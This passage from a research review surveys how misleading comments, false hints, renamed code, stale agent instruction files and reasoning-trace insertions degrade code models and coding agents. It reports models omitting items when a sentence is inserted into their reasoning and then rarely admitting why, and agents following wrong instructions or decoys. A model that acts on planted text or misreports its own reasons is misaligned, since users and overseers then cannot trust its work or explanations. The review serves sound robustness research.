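Text inserted into a model's own reasoning can be even more influential. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They chose 50 questions for which one item, such as Einstein, nearly always appeared. Then, at the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a sentence instructing it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave an absurd reason, hatred of humans, and others gave a more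 plausible one. Afterwards, they asked each model why it had omitted the item.

| Model | Item listed, no insertion (%) | Item listed, absurd reason (%) | Item listed, plausible reason (%) | Acknowledged absurd reason (%) | Acknowledged plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

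With 45,000 answers in total, the inserted sentences almost certainly changed the lists. Written reasoning therefore helps produce the answer, and a sentence of doubt can affect everything after it. This offers a simple explanation for the stage in which QwQ began to argue for 12. Once QwQ had written that the output should be 12, it was continuing a text that contained that sentence as well as the traces that gave −1.

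The effect is probably smaller when a model predicts a program's output, because the model can catch a false statement each time it traces the code. A list of great scientists, by contrast, has no single correct answer, so nothing in the question contradicts a decision to leave Einstein out.

Where a sentence appears also affects how the model treats it. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues placed an instruction to leave out Lincoln in either the user's message or the model's reasoning. The model attributed the instruction to the user in the first case and adopted it as its own decision in the second. A comment in a program starts out as someone else's statement, and in the `minimumSum` run QwQ at first treated it as a puzzle to resolve. On this view, the comment becomes more dangerous when the model restates it as its own conclusion.

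The low acknowledgement rates are a reason not to rely on a model's own account of its mistakes. When asked about Einstein, models often gave plausible reasons unrelated to the inserted sentence, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Asking QwQ why it kept checking would probably not show which explanation is right.

### Following an instruction after judging it wrong

The strongest support for the specification explanation comes from experiments on repairing code. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models 538 faulty Python programs with tests that a correct version should pass. The models were GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model had to repair every program with a correct instruction, with a confident but wrong one, and with no instruction.

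One program, which moved a walker around a grid, crashed because it called a method `to_back` that was actually named `to_backt`. The wrong instruction identified a different method, `to_right`, as the cause and described how to rewrite it. Following the instruction left the spelling mistake in place, and the tests still failed.

The models repaired bugs most often when the instructions were correct. The three open-weight models succeeded less often with wrong instructions than with none. Yet when Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the models whether each wrong instruction identified the real cause of the bug, the models usually answered that it didn't. A model may therefore be able to recognise a false statement about code and still act on it.

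Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway, which goes slightly beyond their evidence. The models judged the instructions in a separate request that asked only for a verdict, so they may not have made the same judgement while repairing the code. The statistical test cited for the gap between knowing and following compares repairs under correct and wrong instructions. It confirms that wrong instructions do harm but doesn't measure whether the models recognised them as wrong.

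The parallel with CodeCrash is also imperfect. A model that follows an instruction to change `to_right` is doing what the user asked, whereas a hint such as "The return value is 12" only describes the code. Researchers could test whether models read such hints as specifications by changing the wording. If "This function should return 12" caused much more rechecking than "An earlier version returned 12", that would suggest models respond to the implied requirement. If both had the same effect, the number itself would be the more likely cause.

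More reasoning didn't improve the repairs. Jaiswal and colleagues compared no, low and medium reasoning on a sample of 100 programs. Most models succeeded less often as the level rose, because they used up their tokens before writing any code. GPT-5.3 Codex still produced code at the higher levels, but with no meaningful gain. Running out of tokens is different from reasoning towards a wrong answer, and a higher token limit might have changed the result. The models also received no outside instructions in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether more reasoning would help a model reject a wrong instruction.

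Jaiswal and colleagues gave models up to five more attempts at each program they had failed to repair without instructions, showing them a failing test each time. Most of the successful repairs came in the first two attempts. After that, the models tended to return to the same parts of the code and make similar changes, much as OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating its mistake on the divisibility problem.

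The models repaired even fewer programs when they started from code damaged by several rounds of wrong instructions. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute this to the damage, but they had selected these programs because wrong instructions had already made them worse, and such programs may have been harder to repair from the start. Testing the models on the original faulty versions of the same programs would show how much the damage mattered.

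## Remedies, and coding agents that can run the program

An obvious remedy for false comments is to tell the model to ignore them. Lam and colleagues tried this with three models on LiveCodeBench, adding a sentence to the prompt that told the models to disregard comments and anything else that isn't code. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Way of answering | Original | Comments | Comments, told to ignore them | Hints | Hints, told to ignore them |
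|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | With steps | 92.1 | 70.2 | 82.1 | 90.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 64.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | With steps | 94.4 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Direct | 54.9 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 32.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | With steps | 90.4 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

When the models answered directly, the instruction barely changed their scores. DeepSeek-V3 gained two points on programs with misleading comments, which left it 26 points below its original score, and every other score moved by less than a point. When the models wrote out their steps, DeepSeek-V3 gained 12 points, or about 57 problems, but was still 10 points below its original score. GPT-4o gained two points and Qwen2.5-72B less than one, which may be noise.

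Lam and colleagues conclude that models can't fully ignore misleading text. The difference between the two ways of answering suggests that this is because a model that answers immediately has no trace to use in place of the comment.

The instruction may also have done more than make DeepSeek-V3 ignore comments. With false hints and the instruction, the model scored 94.6%, higher than its 92.1% on the original programs, which contained no hints. If the instruction made it trace code more carefully in general, part of the 12-point gain would also have appeared on programs without comments. Testing the model on the original programs with the instruction added would show whether this happened.

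Misleading names are no easier to counteract. Shen and colleagues tried both prompts and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), but neither closed the gap between scores with informative names and those with missing or misleading ones. They note that other interventions might still work. Rong and colleagues propose steering a trained model's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token draws on the others. This requires no retraining, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

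### Cleaning the code first

Users can delete all comments with a script instead of asking a model to ignore the false ones. This would work perfectly in CodeCrash, because the original programs have no comments, so the script would remove only false comments.

True comments can help a model, but the script deletes them too. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol look for security flaws in C and C++ programs, with tools for searching files and running commands. It succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code and 53.3% without the comments. These figures are consistent with 30 attempts per version, so the difference may be only three attempts.

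Removing dead code leaves most comments in place, but it's hard to do safely. A tool can safely delete a branch under `if False`. To delete one under `if s != s`, it has to know the type of `s`, because the condition is never true for a string but is true for the floating-point value "not a number". In a large project, a function that looks unused may have callers in another file. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, point out that some programs inspect their own structure, so even a method that never runs can affect what they do. Deleting a disabled branch can also remove an accurate comment explaining why someone disabled it.

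Better names usually come from another model. In Guzmán Lorenzo's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 often kept plausible but wrong names even while correctly describing the calculation beside them. True comments are good evidence for what a variable should be called, so a cleaning tool that deletes comments before choosing names loses some of the information it needs. If the tool keeps the comments, it has to update any that mention the old names, or they will no longer match the code.

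### Training on executions and rewritten programs

Training might remove models' dependence on names and comments, for example by showing them what programs do when they run. Ordinary code contains little of this. The line `x = foo(y)` shows a model how people write function calls, but not which values `x` takes or which branches `foo` follows.

*CodeAlchemy* (2026) is a large attempt to fill this gap. It added logging to programs, generated tests for them, and recorded each variable change, branch and loop iteration. It ran every file three times and discarded the roughly 75% whose traces were empty or inconsistent, leaving 1.3 million code-trace pairs in 14 programming languages.

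A model trained on such traces should be better at predicting outputs, but it may still be just as sensitive to names. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) lists several earlier models trained with execution data and notes the underlying assumption that such training makes models internalise what programs mean. It tests models by changing the rules of the language while keeping the program the same, to see whether they apply the rules they are given or the ones they learned in training.

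Results on existing models give some reason for doubt. In the 2025 version of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study, SemCoder's score rose more than those of the other five models when solving either the original or the renamed program counted as a success. Its answers therefore changed a great deal with the names, even though it had learned to describe executions in words. Spiess and colleagues likewise found that small models trained to reason became much more accurate but not much more robust.

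This makes sense if the traces come from well-named programs, because a model can then learn to associate values with names as well as with operations. Rewritten programs provide something the traces lack, which is different code with the same behaviour. *SemRep* (2026) trains a model on such rewrites before training it to edit code. The paper then measures robustness with edits to descriptions, syntax and layout adapted from *ReCode*. It uses only one of its two benchmarks for this, since the other consists mainly of calls to a machine-learning library, which leave little to rewrite.

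Mahmud and colleagues cite four studies from 2021 to 2024 in which changes to training or architecture made neural models of code more robust. But Zhu and colleagues argue that training on varied code can't be an effective remedy, since leading models are still sensitive to real edits despite having vast numbers of them in their training data. This argument goes too far, because the training data may include both versions of a function without any signal that they behave identically. *SemRep* trains on this relationship.

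### Limits on reasoning

A limit of 20,000 tokens would have stopped QwQ-32B's four collapses, but cutting those runs short would have removed only about 3% of the tokens the model used on the LiveCodeBench problems with false hints. Most of the extra tokens came from ordinary runs that ended with the right answer. Forcing an answer at the cut-off could have added at most four correct answers out of 479.

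With low reasoning effort, o3-mini did better than with high effort on programs with false hints, but worse on programs with misleading comments. A user who doesn't know which kind of false text a program contains therefore can't choose the better setting in advance. Limiting reasoning is less risky on easy problems, where Marjanović and colleagues found that much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was unnecessary.

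A stopping rule could depend on the content of the reasoning instead of its length. QwQ traced `minimumSum` twice and got −1 both times before it mentioned the hint, so a rule that stopped it after two matching traces would have produced the right answer. The same rule would also accept any mistake that a model makes twice in a row, which Pipis and colleagues saw happen. A simpler safeguard is to stop a run once it has repeated the same passage many times, as QwQ did with thousands of repetitions of "Hmm". This would save tokens without interrupting useful work, but it would come too late to prevent the confusion that led to the loop.

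### Exercises that an agent can solve by running a file

These remedies matter most for a model that has to work out the result without running the program. A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it search files, run commands, edit code and read the results over many turns. If a user asks what `minimumCost(s='0011')` returns, an agent can run the function and see that it returns 2, even if a comment gives a different number.

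Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, show how completely an agent can settle a question about a program by running it. They used 16 Python security exercises in which the agent has to recover a hidden piece of text. They made 24 versions of each exercise, all with the same solution. Some versions had new names or extra code, and others had also gone through an obfuscation tool that makes the code nearly unreadable. Nine models in 13 configurations attempted every version five times.

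In three of the exercises, the agent only has to run a file, sometimes with an input. Nearly all the models solved every version of these, often without trying to undo the changes. The other 13 require an agent to read the code before it knows what to run or modify. If we assume that the agents always solved the first three, we can estimate their success on the rest:

| Version | Success on all 16 exercises (%) | Estimated success on the 13 that require reading (%) |
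|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 98 |
| New names | 97.3 | 97 |
| Added comments | 97.0 | 96 |
| Several kinds of added code, with comments | 64.0 | 56 |
| The same, with new names | 55.7 | 45 |
| Obfuscation tool alone | 28.4 | 12 |

New names and added comments had little effect on their own. Honarvar and colleagues conclude from this that models can tell when comments are misleading, but their comments were a milder test than CodeCrash's because they were either general programming statements or meaningless strings, and nothing ensured that a comment contradicted the line beside it.

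The added loops, conditions, functions and comments lowered success by 34 points when combined, twice the 17-point sum of their separate effects. Extra length is unlikely to explain the difference, since the researchers kept the combined versions about as long as those with a single kind of insertion. But in the combined versions, one piece of added code could sit inside another, which may have made the added code harder to separate from the working code.

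The agents responded by searching more. Across all models, they called tools 4,440 times on the original exercises and 8,776 times on the combined versions. They used the text-search command `grep` 1,786 times on the combined versions, although it wasn't among their ten most common tools on the originals. The changes seldom led the agents to a false conclusion, since almost 98% of all failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit and only about 1% from submitting three wrong answers.

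High reasoning had no consistent effect. It improved GPT-5.1's standing against the other models, slightly lowered that of Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max, and left Kimi K2's about the same. Reasoning tokens counted towards the same limit as tool calls, so reasoning helped only if it was more useful than the tool calls it displaced.

### Repairing altered programs

Running a program once usually doesn't reveal everything needed to repair it. A failing test shows that something is wrong, but the programmer still has to find the cause and choose a fix.

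Rabbi and Yang (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, tested this task without agents. They applied eight kinds of edit to small faulty Java functions and gave the resulting 1,450 versions to five older models trained for repair. Each model proposed ten patches per bug without running any of them, and a bug counted as repaired if at least one patch passed the tests. Renaming a single local variable lowered the published scores by 50% to 57%.

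The true drop was probably a little larger than these scores suggest. The scores for this edit cover 100 bugs, so each should be a whole percentage, but none is. All ten match n/(100 + n), where n is the number of repaired bugs, as if the repaired bugs had been counted twice in the total. If so, the model CodeT5-base's 24.81% would be 33 out of 133, and its 12.28% would be 14 out of 114. It would then have repaired 33 of the 100 original bugs and 14 of the renamed ones, a drop of 58%.

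Renaming a parameter instead of a local variable changed the scores by less than 6% in relative terms, and two of the five models improved. The researchers chose both kinds of name the same way, so a general dependence on meaningful names can't explain the difference. These models are far smaller than the ones current agents use.

Mahmud and colleagues tested agents on 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. They combined four models with two harnesses. For each issue, they ran every combination 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 altered versions, for 17,280 runs in all. Repeating the runs on the original project let them separate the effect of the edits from an agent's ordinary inconsistency.

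Each altered version combined three of 14 kinds of edit. Two of the 14 kinds added dead code containing words from the issue description, so that a search for those words would also return the dead code. The edits lowered the average success rate in 13 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The largest drop was 6.7 points, and six of the drops were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant change on average, counting both rises and drops, so the overall effect is probably real, though small.

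It was also very uneven, with three issues accounting for about two-thirds of the largest drop. Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified with one harness and 5.2 with the other, making it the most robust of the four models with the first harness and the least robust with the second. A model's robustness in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness in another.

The decoys sometimes misled the agents. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the issue and was misled by the dead code. Other agents got around the decoys in ways that no output-prediction test allows. MiniMax M2.5, for example, looked through a project's history, noticed that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version.

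### Familiar projects under new names

Drops are larger when the edits change the names an agent uses to navigate the project. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a translation layer between the agent and the project. The layer gave files, classes and functions new but natural-looking names, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and converted the agent's commands back to the original names before running them. They also reworded the issue, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code near the fault.

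On SWE-bench Verified, all four changes together lowered success by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of having leaked into training data. The name changes accounted for most of the drop, lowering success by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own. Rewording the issue made no difference to two models and lowered the third's success by 2 points.

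The agents used more than 80% of their extra actions to find and read code. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same patch both times.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the agents partly remembered these projects. They gave models an issue piece by piece, without the code, and had experts check whether the replies contained details that weren't in the prompt. Each model showed signs of prior knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it could recall parts of the actual patch or tests.

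To separate memory from difficulty, they also applied the changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The agent solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the changes, which supports the memory explanation. But if the changes had reduced success by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the agent would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference of four or five tasks.

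Messy or misleading code often makes an agent's runs cost more even when it doesn't change how often they succeed. In Mahmud and colleagues' study, successful runs on altered SWE-bench Verified projects cost up to 23% more than successful runs on the originals. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared tidy and messy versions of six projects in 660 runs of the agent Claude Code. The pass rate didn't change, but on the tidy versions the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, used its analysis tool to define tidiness, and dropped about a tenth of the runs as outliers. Even so, their result is in the same direction as those of the other two studies.

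### Outdated instructions and misread tests

Agents also encounter false text that nobody planted. Many projects contain an instruction file that tells agents how to run the tests or where to find things, and these files can become outdated as the code changes. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs. Each of the 732 runs used the outdated instruction, a corrected version, or a file with the instruction removed.

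The agents followed an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and outdated directions for adding a component in 55 of 80. They never followed an outdated description of where some code was, because none of the tasks required that code. In all three conditions, they fixed the bug in nearly every run.

Running the outdated command didn't always expose the mistake. The test folder had moved, so the command ran no tests, but the system still reported success because the agents had passed the output through another command that finished normally. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the old command, its first check after fixing the bug tested nothing, though Sonnet usually noticed and recovered within a few steps. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' runs, Kimi K2.5 also misread a test result. It blamed the failure on a harmless altered string and submitted an incorrect patch that it had decided was sound.

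Removing the false instruction was less useful than correcting it. Sonnet typically needed 5.8 tool calls with the correct test command and 7.8 with either the outdated command or none. With no command, it needed the extra calls to work out how to run the tests. Deleting a false comment from a program may likewise be less useful than correcting it when a true comment would save the model some work. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next agent would encounter the same mistake.

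A short instruction can be more effective with agents than it was in CodeCrash. In an experiment by Xu and Wu, cited by Mehtiyev and colleagues, 40 Python projects had instruction files that demanded a different coding style from the existing code. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of choices, but a sentence telling them to prioritize the existing code reversed this preference. That sentence directed the agents to code they could look up, whereas a model answering directly has nothing to consult. The task was also easier, since copying a style doesn't require tracing a program.

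### Looking for vulnerabilities

Zhu and colleagues' agents had to find a flaw in a C or C++ project and produce an input that crashes the program. Running the program can confirm that an input causes a crash, but it doesn't show which part of a large project to examine first.

The researchers tested nine combinations of model and harness, with models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2. They compared six standard edits, such as renaming and dead code, with 21 edits based on changes programmers ordinarily make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. After each edit, they ran the project's tests, replayed inputs collected over 48 hours of automated testing, and confirmed that the flaw was still there. The average success rate was 32.8% on the original code, 26.9% after the standard edits and 19.1% after the edits based on ordinary changes.

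In a closer look at 109 failed runs on six tasks, about 80% ended with the agent submitting an input that triggered no flaw, rather than running out of money or tokens. In the security exercises of Honarvar and colleagues, by contrast, agents that failed mostly reached their token limit. Those agents could often tell that they hadn't yet found the hidden text, whereas an agent looking for a flaw can mistake a wrong theory for a finished answer.

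Larger budgets and more reasoning raised success on altered code, but not to the level reached on the original code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, success on the original code stayed at 63.3% once the budget reached $2 per task. On code altered by six of the most damaging edits, success rose until the budget reached $4, then levelled off at about 42%. When the reasoning setting was varied, success on the original code rose from 20.0% with no reasoning to 63.3% at the high setting, but the best result on the altered code was 33.2%, at the maximum setting.

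Zhu and colleagues also tested a form of code cleaning in which the agent rewrote the project before looking for the flaw. When they told the agent which edit they had made, it regained an average of 25.9 points after standard edits but only 3.5 after the more natural ones. A model can replace a meaningless name or delete an obviously useless branch, but it's much harder for it to recognise a sensible reorganisation as something to undo.

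Part of the drop may come from task selection, because the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. They had found that an agent's result can change between neighbouring versions of a project that behave identically and contain the same flaw. If some versions are easier, choosing tasks by success on one version will favour the easy ones, and almost any edit will then seem harmful. Success also fell when they applied four of the natural edits in reverse, which fits this explanation. But the same bias affects the standard edits, so it doesn't explain why the natural ones lowered success more.

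### Why agent results aren't comparable with output prediction

A six-point drop for an agent doesn't measure the same weakness as a six-point drop in CodeCrash. In output prediction, the model reads the whole program, including every edit, and only one value is correct. An agent reads part of a project and may never open an altered file, and many different patches can pass the same tests. Mahmud and colleagues' edits also targeted only about 7% of the source lines, whereas CodeCrash's misleading comments could label every line of a function.

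The harness also affects the size of a drop. On Zhu and colleagues' original tasks, GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 53.3% of attempts with one harness, 30.0% with another and 20.0% with a third. The natural edits lowered these rates by 21, 13 and 8.5 percentage points. The relative losses are nearly equal, at 40% to 44%, so comparing the drops in points would make the strongest harness seem the most sensitive to the edits.

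CodeCrash's hints place a believable but false result beside working code. None of the studies that altered code for agents did this. An agent could test such a hint by running the function once, but only if it judged a check necessary. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, agents took an outdated path from an instruction file, but they mentioned the file before first using the path in only 2 of 133 runs.
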